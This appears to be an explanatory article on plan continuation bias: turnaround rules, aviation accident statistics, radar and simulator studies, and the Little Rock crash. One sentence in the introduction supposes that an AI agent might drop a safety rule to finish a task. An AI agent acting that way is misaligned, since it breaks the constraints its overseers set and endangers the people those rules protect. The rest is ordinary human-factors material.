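# Plan continuation bias and how turnaround rules give way near a goal

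## What a turnaround rule does and what it means to continue past it

A turnaround rule is a limit, set in advance, at which an attempt must stop whether or not it has succeeded. The limit may be a time of day, a quantity of fuel, a weather minimum or a state of the aircraft. People who set such rules often break them, and many pilots and climbers believe this happens most readily near the goal. Psychologists who study aviation use the term plan continuation bias for the underlying tendency to keep to a plan after conditions have changed enough to call for a different one. Pilots call it get-there-itis or press-on-itis, and people in the US space programme call it go fever.

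Most of the research comes from aviation, with some from mountaineering and from laboratory experiments on money already spent. An approver (a person with authority to allow, refuse or stop a plan that someone else carries out) may also feel the pull to continue late in a plan. An AI agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task) might drop a safety rule to finish.

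### Three limits and their fallbacks

A climber who reaches the summit still has to get down. The US National Park Service tells visitors to the high peaks of Rocky Mountain National Park to set a turnaround time and stick to it. The Appalachian Mountain Club's *The Right Time to Bail* adds that a group should plan to be back before sunset and will move at the pace of its slowest member. A tired and excited climber near the top is poorly placed to work out when to turn back. *Knowing when to turn back when you're in the woods* (Bangor Daily News, 2016) recommends setting the time during planning, when there are no other distractions, and allowing for fatigue and failing light.

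A fuel limit works in much the same way. Suppose a small aircraft burns 30 litres an hour and would need 80 minutes to fly home, and the pilot wants to land with 15 litres in reserve. The flight home needs 40 litres, so the pilot must turn back when 55 remain. Turning back at half a tank is not a safe rule, because a wind that helped on the way out will slow the aircraft on the way back.

For an airliner coming in to land, the turnaround rule applies at a set height. *Stabilized Approach*, a briefing note from the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, recommends that the aircraft be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in clear conditions. Stable means, among other things, that the aircraft is on the correct path and in its landing configuration, descends at no more than 1,000 feet a minute, and flies between its reference landing speed and 20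 knots above it. If the aircraft fails any of the criteria at the set height, the approach is unstable and the crew should go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away.

A fallback is a course of action that still leads to safety if someone abandons the plan now. The climber's fallback is the descent, the pilot's is the flight home, and the airline crew's is the go-around. Past the summit hour or the fuel minimum, the fallback begins to fail, but an airliner below 500 feet can usually still go around. Airlines typically train crews that either pilot can call for a go-around until the thrust reversers deploy, according to the trade publication AIN (2017). The 500-foot limit seems to exist largely to protect the crew's judgement. Berman and Dismukes (2006), in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Pressing the Approach*, drew on a NASA study of 19 airline accidents and argued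 that recovering an unstable aircraft takes so much attention that pilots can no longer assess whether the landing will work out.

### Working out the latest turning time

For a limit of time, the rule comes from a subtraction:

latest turning time at position x = time limit − return time from x − margin

The time limit is the hour by which the party must be safe. The return time is how long the way back takes from the party's current position, and the margin covers errors in the other two figures. For example, if a party must be in camp by 18:30, the descent from the summit takes 3.5 hours, and the party wants a one-hour margin, it must leave the summit by 14:00. From a lower point the way back is shorter, so the party can turn around later.

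| Position (invented figures) | Descent to camp | Latest turning time | Time in hand at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 3 h 30 min | 14:00 | none |
| Upper ridge | 2 h 45 min | 14:45 | 45 min |
| Shoulder | 2 h | 15:30 | 1 h 30 min |
| Top of the glacier | 1 h | 16:30 | 2 h 30 min |

Climbers usually remember a single turnaround time rather than a table of times for each point on the route, and a 14:00 rule is exact only at the summit. At the shoulder it turns people back 90 minutes before they need to go, so a climber there at 14:00 is right to think it too strict for that spot. But continuing upward uses up that spare time quickly, because the climb itself takes time and also lengthens the descent. If the climb from the shoulder to the summit takes two hours, the party tops out at 16:00 and reaches camp at 19:30, an hour after the limit and with no margin left. The fixed time forbids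 some safe climbing, but it doesn't forbid any summit the party could have reached in time, because anyone still below the top at 14:00 will get there after 14:00.

The same calculation can also justify turning back before the turnaround time. The climber in The Mountaineers' *The Importance of Turnaround Times* had 40 minutes left before the turnaround time but needed two and a half hours to reach the summit, and rising temperatures could cause rockfall and icefall on the way down. The climber turned back then; continuing for another 40 minutes would only have made the descent longer.

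A turnaround time is based on estimates made before the party sets out. If the party tires or the snow softens, the return will take longer than estimated, so the latest safe time to turn back moves earlier while the agreed time stays the same.

Control engineers use a version of this idea that doesn't depend on a set time. A vehicle may execute a segment of its plan only if that segment ends in a state from which a backup manoeuvre can reach safety. If the next segment doesn't, the vehicle carries out the backup manoeuvre it already has. This is a fallback requirement, a rule that lets a plan proceed only while a workable fallback exists. A turnaround time is a rough version of it that a tired person can check with a watch.

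Airliners appear to meet this requirement even at low heights. Greg Marshall of the Flight Safety Foundation told AIN that most properly loaded aircraft can stop their descent and climb away safely from 300 feet, even when descending at twice the normal rate. The foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* accordingly proposed that an aircraft "should be" in its landing configuration at 1,000 feet and "should be" stable at 500, but "must be" stable at 300, or the crew must go around.

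The choice between "should" and "must" matters because nobody may trade a hard constraint for the goal, but someone who wants the goal enough will break a penalised rule and accept the penalty. An airline can turn a limit into a penalised rule without meaning to. Berman and Dismukes suggest that when procedures read as strong suggestions, pilots may give too much weight to schedule and cost, perhaps without realising it.

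### Where the term comes from

The name grew out of work at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, Orasanu and Martin (1998) reviewed 37 accidents in which the US National Transportation Safety Board had identified crew behaviour as a cause. The board had concluded that tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of them. In those cases, crews commonly kept to their original plan when conditions suggested that another course might be more prudent. Orasanu and Martin described this pattern but did not name it.

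In *Identifying Error Inducing Contexts in Aviation* (1999), Martin, Davison and colleagues then searched the board's collection of decision errors for common patterns. The phrase "plan continuation errors" had appeared in print by 2000, in *Weather-Related Decision Errors* by Burian, Orasanu and Hitt. Later authors tend to cite a 2001 book chapter by Orasanu, Martin and Davison instead. In *Risk Perception* (2002), Orasanu, Fischer and Davison cited that chapter when they classified about three-quarters of the tactical decision errors as plan continuation errors.

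In this literature, a plan continuation error is a single decision to continue despite signs that the plan should change. Investigators and researchers apply the label afterwards, often to flights that ended badly. Orasanu and Martin conceded in a footnote that they could not know how often pilots had continued in very similar circumstances without harm. Their count therefore describes what accidents have in common, but not how often pilots err or how dangerous it is to continue.

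By 2006 NASA researchers were also writing of a bias, a stronger claim because it offers a cause. *The Limits of Expertise* (Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos, 2006) described an unconscious bias that appears to grow stronger as an activity nears completion and may keep people from noticing subtle cues that conditions have changed. Usage has since drifted. *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes* (Rosser, 2025) defines the bias as a desire to continue despite obvious cues, and treats "bias" and "error" as near synonyms. A pilot who misses subtle cues is in a different state of mind from one who sees obvious cues and wants to continue, but the accident record that gave rise to the term often cannot show which state a pilot was in.

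### Neighbouring ideas

The FAA's *Just a Bit Biased* (2024), an article for pilots from the US aviation regulator, explains that plan continuation bias gets worse closer to the destination, and that the emotion, money and time already invested add to it. The first is the completion effect, a greater willingness to continue because little remains to be done, whatever one has spent. The second is a separate effect, the sunk cost effect, which is a greater willingness to continue because of what one has already spent and cannot recover.

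On a mountain, sunk cost and closeness to the summit increase together, since each hour of climbing adds to what the climber has invested and shortens the distance left. Researchers could isolate the sunk cost effect by comparing two climbers at the same spot, one who had paid for the trip and one who had won it in a raffle. They could isolate the completion effect by comparing climbers who had invested the same amount but were at different distances from the top.

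Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after news that it is failing, as when a firm funds a second year of a product that sold poorly in its first. A crew, however, can continue an approach without committing new resources, just by not changing the plan.

Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to accept repeated departures from a rule because no harm has followed. It builds up over many flights or climbs, often across a whole organisation, while plan continuation bias acts within a single one. Normalization can make it easier to continue the next time, since a crew that has landed safely from a dozen unstable approaches will probably see less risk in another.

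Goal pressure is anything that raises the felt or actual value of finishing, such as nearness, money, reputation, passengers, a deadline or a reward. It need not involve a mistake. Rosser contrasts a flight to get lunch, which can wait another day, with a flight to deliver an organ for transplant. The transplant pilot feels more pressure but also has a better reason to accept some risk. The time to allow for that reason is before departure, when the pilot can calmly choose a thinner margin.

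### Continuations that look alike from outside

Someone watching an aircraft descend past its limit while still unstable cannot tell why the crew is continuing. The pilots may not have noticed, they may be breaking the rule knowingly, or they may have a good reason.

Even after a full investigation, it can be hard to tell whether a crew knowingly continued past a turnaround rule, as the case of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 shows. On 5 March 2000 the aircraft approached Burbank, California, high and fast. At 1,000 feet, the height by which the airline's procedures called for a stable approach, it was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. It touched down more than 40 knots above its target speed, crashed through a blast fence and came to rest near a service station. Two passengers were seriously hurt. The captain said afterwards that he had no idea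 the speed was so high, and Berman and Dismukes attribute this to the crew having more to do than they could attend to.

Rosser uses the same flight as an example of an anti-authority attitude. He cites what the captain said when calling for more flap than the speed allowed, "it won't go, I know that." Both readings have some support. The captain evidently knew he was too fast for the flaps but may not have known by how much. The first officer could see that the aircraft was outside the limits for a stable approach, but he kept quiet because the captain seemed to be doing all he could to correct it.

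The distinction matters because an alarm or a spoken callout may help a pilot who has not noticed, but does little for one who already knows. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go Around Decision Making & Execution Project* (2017) addressed cases in which crews know, calling them "intentional non-compliance". Crews go around from only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), and it is hard to believe that all the rest failed to notice.

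Some exceptions are justified, and a good rule can provide for some of them beforehand. Under the Flight Safety Foundation's criteria, a crew that needs to descend faster than 1,000 feet a minute, or faces an unusual procedure, holds a special briefing about the deviation. Exceptions that people devise on the way are harder to judge. Orasanu and colleagues asked airline pilots to think aloud as they worked through two hypothetical situations that unfolded in stages. In the first, a take-off already four hours late with possible windshear (a sudden change in the wind), 64 percent chose to go. In the second, an approach on Christmas Eve with weather delays and an airport curfew approaching, 66 percent chose to divert. Of the pilots who took the riskier course, 90 percent attached specific precautions, such as a full-power take-off, a request for priority handling, or a switch to a closer alternate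 airport to avoid running short of fuel.

The closer alternate is a good model of a justified exception. It shortens the way to safety, so the latest turning point moves later and the crew has a fallback throughout. A reliable new forecast that delays the storm by two hours has a similar effect because it extends the time limit. Being near the goal does not move the turning point, because the turning-time formula does not include the distance still to go. A climber's descent is no shorter because the top is only twenty minutes away. Continuing can also be justified when the fallback has become more dangerous than the goal. For example, a crew with a fire on board may do better to land from an untidy approach than to climb away.

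Pilots themselves may not know whether they have read the weather correctly or are talking themselves into the riskier option. In Orasanu and colleagues' study, favourable assessments of the conditions made up 12.5 percent of the talk of pilots who took the riskier option, against 6 percent for those who took the more cautious one. Either explanation could account for the difference. The researchers concluded that neither scenario had a single correct interpretation, and the transcripts did not show where the pilots' different concerns came from.

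## How often pilots continue into bad weather, and whether nearness to the destination matters

Articles about pilot safety often cite figures of 75 percent and 42 percent for how common plan continuation errors are. These figures come from different sets of accidents, and neither is a percentage of flights. To find out whether pilots are more willing to continue near the destination, researchers have had to study simulator flights and radar records of ordinary flights.

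### Counts from accidents

The 75 percent figure comes from the 37 accidents that Orasanu and Martin reviewed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first grouped these accidents together in its 1994 study *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*. US airlines flying larger aircraft had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The board carried out major investigations of 75 of them, and in 37 of those it named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor.

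The board's staff listed 302 errors in the 37 cases. Fifty-one were tactical decision errors, and the 75 percent is a share of these. If Orasanu and colleagues worked from all 51, they classified about 38 as plan continuation errors, or roughly one in eight of all the errors listed.

The share was likely to be high because the board's definition of a tactical decision error included failing to change course after a signal to do so. A single approach could also count as several errors. The study lists 16 failures by captains to go around, but these come from only 10 accidents. In two accidents, the captain passed more than one height at which the airline's limits called for a go-around.

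The figure has sometimes changed as people repeated it. Minnesota Flyer's *Newsbrief* (2019), quoting a handbook of aerospace physiology, correctly gives it as a share of tactical decision errors. The NTSB itself was less careful in its report on a hard landing at New York's LaGuardia airport in 2013. The captain had noticed at about 500 feet that the flaps were wrongly set, and the crew continued, although the airline required the correct setting by 1,000 feet. Lacagnina (2015), in *'I Got It'*, quotes the board's report as saying that "about 75 percent of accidents were the result of plan-continuation errors". If this is the same figure, it cannot be right, because only 25 of the 37 accidents, or 68 percent, involved a tactical decision error of any kind.

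The 42 percent figure comes from the Flight Safety Foundation's *Killers in Aviation* (1998). A task force studied 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing between 1984 and 1997, and judged whether each of 64 possible causal factors had played a part. One factor was "press-on-itis", which the task force defined as continuing an approach when conditions suggest otherwise. The analysts found it in 42 percent of cases, ruled it out in another 42 percent and could not tell in the remaining 16 percent. The average case had ten causal factors, so pressing on was not necessarily the main cause in the cases where it was found. North America and Europe were also heavily overrepresented in the sample, because the task force had difficulty getting data from other regions.

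Berman and Dismukes, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, reported that plan continuation bias was apparent in at least nine of the 19 airline accidents in the NASA study, including the overrun at Burbank. Like the 42 percent, this is a count of accidents, but the researchers had to infer the bias from the crews' behaviour.

| Sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 37 US airline accidents, 1978–1990 (NTSB cases, classified later by Orasanu and colleagues) | Tactical decision errors that were plan continuation errors | About three-quarters of tactical decision errors |
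| 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents, 1984–1997 (Flight Safety Foundation) | Cases with "press-on-itis" as one causal factor | 42% yes, 42% no, 16% unknown |
| 287 fatal approach-and-landing accidents worldwide, 1980–1996 (Flight Safety Foundation) | Accidents with "press-on-itis" as a causal factor | Sixth most frequent factor |
| 19 airline accidents (NASA) | Accidents in which the bias was apparent | At least nine |

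These samples consist mostly of airline and other commercial flights. In general aviation, which includes most private flying, a common worry is that pilots navigating by sight will continue into cloud. The NTSB's 2005 study *Risk Factors Associated with Weather-Related General Aviation Accidents* reports that about two-thirds of general aviation accidents in cloud or similarly poor conditions have historically been fatal. This figure does not measure how many pilots fly into cloud, or how many of them had a chance to turn back.

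Incident reports cover flights that ended without a crash, but pilots choose what to report. In its 1994 study, the NTSB cited an analysis of 125 reports about time pressure that airline pilots had filed with NASA's voluntary reporting system. Ninety percent of the time-related errors occurred before the flight or while taxiing out. The analysis shows that pilots also hurry when the destination is still far away, but it did not count plan continuation errors.

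### Why accident counts cannot show that continuing is dangerous

Researchers can't tell from accident samples alone whether continuing raises the risk, because those samples don't show how many crews continued in the same conditions and landed safely.

Let c be the share of accident flights on which the crew continued, and p the share of all flights in the same conditions on which the crew continued. The accident rate among crews that continue is then proportional to c / p, and the rate among crews that turn back is proportional to (1 − c) / (1 − p). Dividing the two gives the relative risk:

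risk of continuing ÷ risk of turning back = (c / p) ÷ ((1 − c) / (1 − p))

Suppose crews continued in 75 percent of the accidents. If half of all crews in the same conditions continue, continuing carries three times the risk of turning back. If 75 percent continue, the risks are equal. If 90 percent continue, continuing carries a third of the risk of turning back. The same accident count fits all three cases, and none of the accident studies measured the share of all crews who continue. The NTSB acknowledged that its study could not compare crews' behaviour on successful and unsuccessful flights.

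Turning back has risks of its own. Crews began a go-around in 17 percent of the 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents that the Flight Safety Foundation task force examined, so the usual fallback did not prevent those events.

The clustering of accidents near the destination is also weak evidence that nearness makes pilots keener to continue. Approach and landing take up about 16 percent of flight time but accounted for about 56 percent of accidents to the world's jet airliners, according to the same task force. An aircraft on approach is slow and close to the ground, and its crew is busy, so accidents would be more common there even if pilots were no keener to continue than they had been an hour earlier.

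Another problem is that researchers had to identify plan continuation errors by judgement, already knowing how each flight had ended. The NTSB had studied the same accidents earlier and considered recording whether each situation presented cues to change the plan, but it dropped the idea because it could not measure the cues objectively from the investigation files.

Orasanu and Martin pointed out that one aircraft may land safely in windshear conditions while the next is caught, even if both crews made the same decision. An investigator who sees only the second flight may call the decision an error because of its outcome. They suggested looking in incident reports for the cues and decisions found in accidents, to see whether researchers could recognise the same errors when nothing bad had followed.

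### Comparing accident flights with ordinary flights

The NTSB's 1994 study included one informative comparison, on delays. Of the 31 accident flights for which the board had information, 17 (55 percent) were running late. The board compared this with government figures for flights at the largest US airports each December from 1987 to 1992, when 17 to 28 percent left late and 21 to 35 percent arrived late. December has heavy holiday traffic and bad weather, so the gap would probably have been wider with figures for a whole year.

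This is consistent with time pressure contributing to accidents, but bad weather could also explain it, since weather can both delay a flight and make it more dangerous. The board cited weather as a factor in seven of the 17 late flights, so weather is a less likely explanation for the other ten. Even in those, the crew may have rushed a checklist rather than continued with a bad plan. The board described its comparisons with ordinary flights as illustrative only.

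The NTSB's 2005 study of general aviation used a case-control method, comparing accident flights with similar flights that had no accident. The board chose this method because a study of accidents alone can mislead if it picks out characteristics that most pilots and flights share. Investigators collected data on 72 accidents in cloud or poor visibility between August 2003 and April 2004. After each accident, study managers contacted pilots who had been flying in the same area at the time, which gave them 135 comparison flights.

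The analysis linked several characteristics of pilots and flights to a higher accident risk. The board proposed remedies to make sure all pilots can recognise hazardous weather and respond safely, to give extra support to pilots whose records suggest a higher risk, and to improve guidance on where to get weather information before a flight.

The study does not seem to have measured whether pilots continued after the weather changed. The board's summary describes data on the flights and aircraft and on the pilots' training, experience, test results and earlier accidents, but no measure of continuation. Such a measure would have been difficult to get, because investigators would have had to ask each comparison pilot what weather they had met and what they did about it. All the comparison pilots were volunteers, and a pilot who had just flown illegally through cloud might not have volunteered.

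### Thunderstorms near Dallas–Fort Worth

The best direct evidence about nearness to the destination comes from radar. In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory studied aircraft arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth and Dallas Love Field. They wanted to help designers of air traffic software predict which storms pilots would fly through. Their 63 hours of data came from nine thunderstorm days in the spring and summer of 1997. About 4,300 aircraft arrived during those hours, and 1,279 of them had a total of 1,952 encounters with storm cells.

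For each encounter, the researchers recorded whether the aircraft flew through the storm or turned to go around it. They graded the rain on the US National Weather Service's six-level scale and treated level 3 and above as heavy weather. Air traffic controllers' rule of thumb is that pilots generally avoid rain at level 3 and above.

More than 25 km from the destination, pilots flew through heavy weather in 157 of 611 encounters, or 26 percent. Within 25 km, they did so in 266 of 297, or 90 percent. The rule of thumb worked well at the longer distances, where the strength of the storm was a good guide to whether a pilot would fly through it. Within 25 km, none of the weather measurements helped predict this, because hardly anyone turned away.

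This is a large difference, and it comes from ordinary flights rather than accidents. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, though. Aircraft often followed one another through the same storms, so the encounters were not independent decisions. A radar reading for the whole column of air can also overstate the rain that an aircraft met, if the pilot passed below the most intense part of the storm.

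Rhoda and Pawlak also compared followers, aircraft whose route another had used within the previous ten minutes, with leaders, whose route none had. Followers flew through heavy weather in 56 percent of encounters (344 of 610) and leaders in 27 percent (79 of 298). Within 25 km of the airport, leaders flew through it in 43 percent of encounters (22 of 51) and followers in more than 90 percent. Leaders near the airport were still more willing to enter heavy weather than the average pilot farther out, but the difference was much smaller.

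Aircraft running late were also more likely to fly through heavy weather. The researchers counted a flight as late if it had already been in the air 15 minutes longer than scheduled when it came within radar range, about 60 nautical miles (111 km) from the airport. More than 25 km out, late aircraft flew through heavy weather in 14 of 36 encounters (39 percent), compared with 31 of 175 (18 percent) for other aircraft. Because this comparison excludes the area around the airport, it is perhaps the study's clearest sign of goal pressure. But it includes only 36 encounters by late aircraft, and storms may have both delayed some of those aircraft and left them fewer clear routes.

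Pilots turned away from storms about half as often at night as during the day. In storms with strong lightning, they turned away in 60 percent of daytime encounters and 31 percent of those at night. In storms without lightning, the figures were 27 and 11 percent. Rhoda and Pawlak had thought that pilots might avoid electrified storms more often after dark, because lightning is easier to see then. They suggested that pilots may judge storms partly by how the clouds look in daylight, or that at night other clouds scatter the flashes and make it hard to tell which storm produced them. The night storms may also have differed in ways that the lightning counts did not capture.

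### Why pilots might behave differently near the airport

Rhoda and Pawlak wrote that, without talking to the pilots, it was impossible to say why they had flown through intense storms. They did not conclude that pilots near the airport were biased. They listed several things that change as an aircraft gets closer to landing, which fall roughly into two groups, cost and information.

Turning away from a storm is more disruptive near the airport. There is less room to go around it, and an aircraft that leaves the approach path may lose its place in the landing sequence. It may then have to abandon the approach, wait in a holding pattern or divert to another airport. In the radar tracks, aircraft that turned away within 25 km of the airport flew much longer paths on average than those that flew through. Farther out, turning away added very little distance. A pilot could therefore sensibly avoid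 a storm 60 km from the airport but fly through an equally worrying one at 10 km.

This explanation does not require any bias, but it does not show that the pilots were right, either. A longer flight costs the airline money, and avoiding that expense may be a poor reason to enter a severe storm. The Dallas data did not allow researchers to separate the effect of this expense from the effect of being near the destination. They would have needed to compare pilots at different distances from landing for whom turning away was equally expensive.

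Pilots near the ground may also see the storm less clearly. Onboard radar picks up more clutter from the terrain there, and it may not show the core of a storm that is higher than the aircraft. A busy crew has less time to look out of the window. If pilots didn't know how strong the storms were, that would help explain why storm strength stopped predicting their behaviour.

The researchers tested part of this idea by comparing aircraft that made several turns to line up with the runway with aircraft that flew almost straight in. Turning adds to the crew's workload and makes it harder to scan ahead with radar, so if these factors explained the results, the turning aircraft should have entered storms more often. They flew through heavy weather near the airport in 67 of 79 encounters (85 percent), compared with 14 of 16 (88 percent) for the straight-in aircraft. This counts against the idea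 that turning makes much difference, though 16 encounters is a small number. Workload in general could still matter, since crews flying straight in are busy too.

In other respects, pilots near the airport are better informed. They share a radio frequency with the aircraft ahead, so they hear about turbulence and abandoned approaches. At many airports, controllers must pass on warnings of windshear near the runway, but they have no such alerts for storms farther away. A pilot who has just heard three crews land without complaint has some evidence that the route is safe.

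That evidence can go out of date quickly, because a storm can strengthen or move in the few minutes between two aircraft. If each crew is relying on the one in front, a long line of aircraft may reflect only one or two independent judgements. Rhoda and Pawlak had no recordings of the radio calls or windshear alerts, so they could not tell whether later crews were responding to good information or just following the aircraft ahead.

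### Later studies at Memphis and Chicago

The Lincoln Laboratory group found a similar pattern at Memphis, Tennessee. In *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace Above Memphis, Tennessee*, Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak (2002) compared aircraft landing at Memphis with others passing overhead. Both groups encountered the same storms, on six days in 1999.

Among 1,187 overflights, the researchers found only six cases of an aircraft flying through level 2 rain, and none of an aircraft flying through anything stronger. The 728 arriving aircraft appeared to fly through rain of level 2 or more 414 times, and turned away from storms 444 times. Looking back on their work around airports, the researchers wrote that weather data could not predict what pilots would do in the last 10 to 15 miles of a flight. Nearly all pilots stayed on course until at least one turned away, even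 when strong storms moved into the approach path.

Because both groups encountered the same storms, different weather near airports cannot explain the result. But the groups also differed in their options. Pilots passing overhead could often fly above the storm, and many did. In 157 cases, a flat radar map suggested that an aircraft had entered rain, but a three-dimensional scan showed that it had passed above everything measurable. Pilots passing overhead could also avoid a storm with a slight turn that added almost no time.

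For crews that were landing, Rhoda and colleagues added two drawbacks of turning away to those listed in the Dallas study. An aircraft that leaves the queue may have to go back through storms it has just steered around, and may meet more on its next approach. Some crews may also have only enough fuel for one attempt before they must divert. For them, turning away still leads to safety, but it uses up their only chance of landing at the planned airport.

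In *Prediction of Terminal-area Weather Penetration based on Operational Factors*, Lin and Balakrishnan (2013) looked again at delays and at following other aircraft. They examined arrivals within 200 km of Chicago O'Hare on eight stormy days in 2008. They trained a statistical model to predict which flights would enter severe weather, then scrambled each piece of information in turn and measured how much accuracy the model lost. A larger loss means the information was more useful.

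Weather within 50 km of the airport was the most useful predictor, with a score of 22.7. The number of aircraft that had used the same path in the previous half hour scored 10.6, and a higher number was associated with a higher chance of entering severe weather. Delay was a weak predictor, with its three measures scoring between 3.9 and 5.5. The Chicago results therefore give some support to the Dallas finding about followers and less to the finding about late aircraft. But the scores measure usefulness for prediction, so a factor with a low score may still matter to some pilots.

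Longer flights were also somewhat more likely to enter severe weather, with a score of 10.6. This could be a sunk cost effect, since these crews had invested more time in the trip, but Lin and Balakrishnan offered more ordinary explanations. Long flights tend to use larger aircraft, which may cope better with storms, and long flights are less likely to be held on the ground in bad weather. The aircraft explanation looks doubtful, because aircraft type was almost useless as a predictor, with a score of 0.3, but the difference in ground holds could still account for the result.

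The study did not measure how each pilot's willingness changed with distance, so it does not fully repeat the Dallas work. But its account of 2 July 2008 shows how a storm's position can produce the same pattern. While a line of storms was some way from the airport, relatively few pilots flew through severe weather, and most of those only clipped the edges. When the same storms reached O'Hare, pilots could no longer go around them and land there, so they had to fly through the storms or divert to another airport.

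### Experiments in flight simulators

In a simulator, researchers can give every pilot the same weather and change only how far into the flight it appears. The most recent experiment of this kind, *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making* (2024), had 36 licensed pilots each fly two simulated trips under visual flight rules, which require a pilot to stay clear of cloud and keep a minimum visibility. On one trip the weather got worse along a coast, and on the other a layer of cloud spread beneath the aircraft as it crossed a mountain range.

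Pilots broke the visual flight rules in 42 percent of the flights. (The Flight Safety Foundation's 42 percent is an unrelated figure, a share of accidents and serious incidents.) On the coastal trip, pilots who had flown farther were more likely to continue into the bad weather. The study's abstract reports no such effect for the mountain trip, so the influence of distance may depend on the kind of weather.

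The coastal result is better evidence of cause than the accident records, because the researchers deliberately varied the distance flown. It fits earlier findings, cited in the study, that weather accidents tend to happen later in planned flights than other accidents do. But on a route of fixed length, as on a mountain, investment and nearness to the goal increase together, so the result could reflect a sunk cost effect, a completion effect or both.

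An earlier simulator experiment by Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) suggests the opposite. Pilots met deteriorating weather either early or late in a cross-country flight, and the researchers measured how far they flew into it before diverting. Those who met it early flew farther into it and were more optimistic about the conditions. If the time and effort already put into the flight had been the main influence, the pilots who met the weather late should have flown farther. The researchers concluded that the pilots who continued had probably misjudged the weather, rather than taken a greater risk because of that investment.

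One of the two experiments measured whether pilots chose to continue, and the other measured how long they took to turn away. A pilot who meets bad weather early may continue to see whether it improves, since there is still plenty of time to divert. That pilot would fly farther into the weather without being any more determined to reach the destination.

The experiments also gave conflicting results on experience. In the 2002 study, pilots with more flying experience diverted sooner, but in the 2024 study, the pilots who continued tended to fly more often and to be better qualified than those who turned back. Those who continued also saw the risks differently and were more willing to accept them. Better training in reading the weather might help a pilot who has misjudged it, but is less likely to change the mind of a skilled pilot who has seen the risk and thinks it acceptable.

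## How warning signs fail to change the plan

A crew may fly into a storm because it is too eager to land, or because it hasn't understood that the storm has arrived. Berman and Dismukes emphasize the second explanation in their Flight Safety Foundation article. They describe how ordinary limits of attention and memory can keep a skilled crew on a failing plan, even if the crew has no special desire to finish it.

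A crew that expects to beat a storm to the airport is less likely to notice signs that the storm is already there, a tendency known as expectation bias. Signs such as a wind report, a glimpse of cloud, or a drop in visibility also arrive one at a time over several minutes, and each may have an innocent explanation. To see what they mean together, a pilot has to hold them in working memory, the small, short-lived store for information in current use, but early reports fade before later ones arrive.

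Continuing a difficult approach creates extra work. Busy pilots make slips, and the slips create more work, a cycle Berman and Dismukes call snowballing workload. Stress narrows their attention to the most pressing task and leaves them with even less working memory. Eventually they only react to events and stop asking whether the approach will work.

Besides misread warning signs, Berman and Dismukes mention company pressures and a common preference for a tiny chance of disaster over a certain but minor loss, such as the delay and fuel cost of a go-around. A pilot with that preference could read every sign correctly and still continue.

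### Flight 1420 at Little Rock

On the night of 1 June 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 left Dallas/Fort Worth for Little Rock, Arkansas, more than two hours late. The crew already had advisories for severe thunderstorms along the route. About 15 minutes into the flight, the airline's dispatcher suggested that they hurry to beat the storms. Hurrying became the plan, so a sign that the storm was closer could look like a reason to go faster.

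At 23:34 the Little Rock controller told the crew that a thunderstorm northwest of the airport was moving through the area. The first officer later said it had looked about 15 miles from the airport, and that he and the captain thought they had "some time". In its 2001 report, the NTSB accepted this belief as reasonable at that stage. Heavy rain had begun at the airport by about 23:38, but the controller did not report it until nearly 23:47.

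At 23:39 the controller issued a windshear alert. The wind had shifted, so the crew asked to land in the opposite direction, on runway 4R. To line up, they had to turn away from the airport. The weather radar scans only ahead of the aircraft, so for about seven minutes it could not show them where the storm was relative to the runway. In that time the controller reported a second part of the storm moving through, and the pilots tried a visual approach but lost sight of the airport behind a cloud. They then accepted a shortened approach, which would get them down sooner but left less time to prepare.

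As the controller reported heavy rain and visibility of less than a mile, the captain said, "we're goin' right into this." The crew were about to pass a turnaround rule, the airline's limit on crosswind, which is the part of the wind that blows across the runway:

crosswind = wind speed × sine of the angle between the wind and the runway

The crosswind limit was 20 knots on a wet runway. It fell to 15 knots when visibility along the runway was less than 4,000 feet, and to 10 knots when it was less than 1,800 feet. Runway 4R points to about 040 degrees. The NTSB calculated the crosswind for the first report below, and the others are worked out with the same formula.

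| Time | Wind the controller reported | Crosswind | Latest runway visibility | Airline's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:47:08 | 350° at 30 knots, gusting to 45 | 23 knots, 34 in gusts | 3,000 ft | 15 knots |
| 23:47:53 | 350° at 32 knots, gusting to 45 | 25 knots, 34 in gusts | 3,000 ft | 15 knots |
| About 23:48:30 | 340° at 31 knots | 27 knots | 1,600 ft | 10 knots |
| 23:49:10 | 330° at 28 knots | 26 knots | 1,600 ft | 10 knots |

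The approach was over the limit from the first of these reports, but the first officer read the wind back as 030 degrees at 45 knots. That wind would have been almost straight down the runway, with a crosswind of only about 8 knots. The NTSB thought the crew probably did not realise then that they had passed the limit. The second report, which came with another windshear alert, gave the correct direction again, and the board concluded that the crew should have recognised at that point that they could not continue. Neither pilot acknowledged the alert, and the captain asked for another 20 knots of approach speed.

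The crew may also have had the wrong limit in mind. Earlier, the captain had recalled the 20-knot figure for a wet runway, and when the first officer took out the manual to check, the captain signalled him to put it away. The cockpit recording contains no mention of the lower limits for poor visibility.

The captain does not seem to have been determined to land regardless of the rules. When he heard that the runway visibility was 3,000 feet, he said, "We can't land on that." The first officer told him, correctly, that the minimum was 2,400 feet, and they carried on. Within a minute the visibility had dropped to 1,600 feet. The captain then remarked that they were already established on the final approach, where federal regulations relaxed the visibility rule and allowed a crew to continue down to 200 feet. The crosswind rule, however, became stricter as visibility fell.

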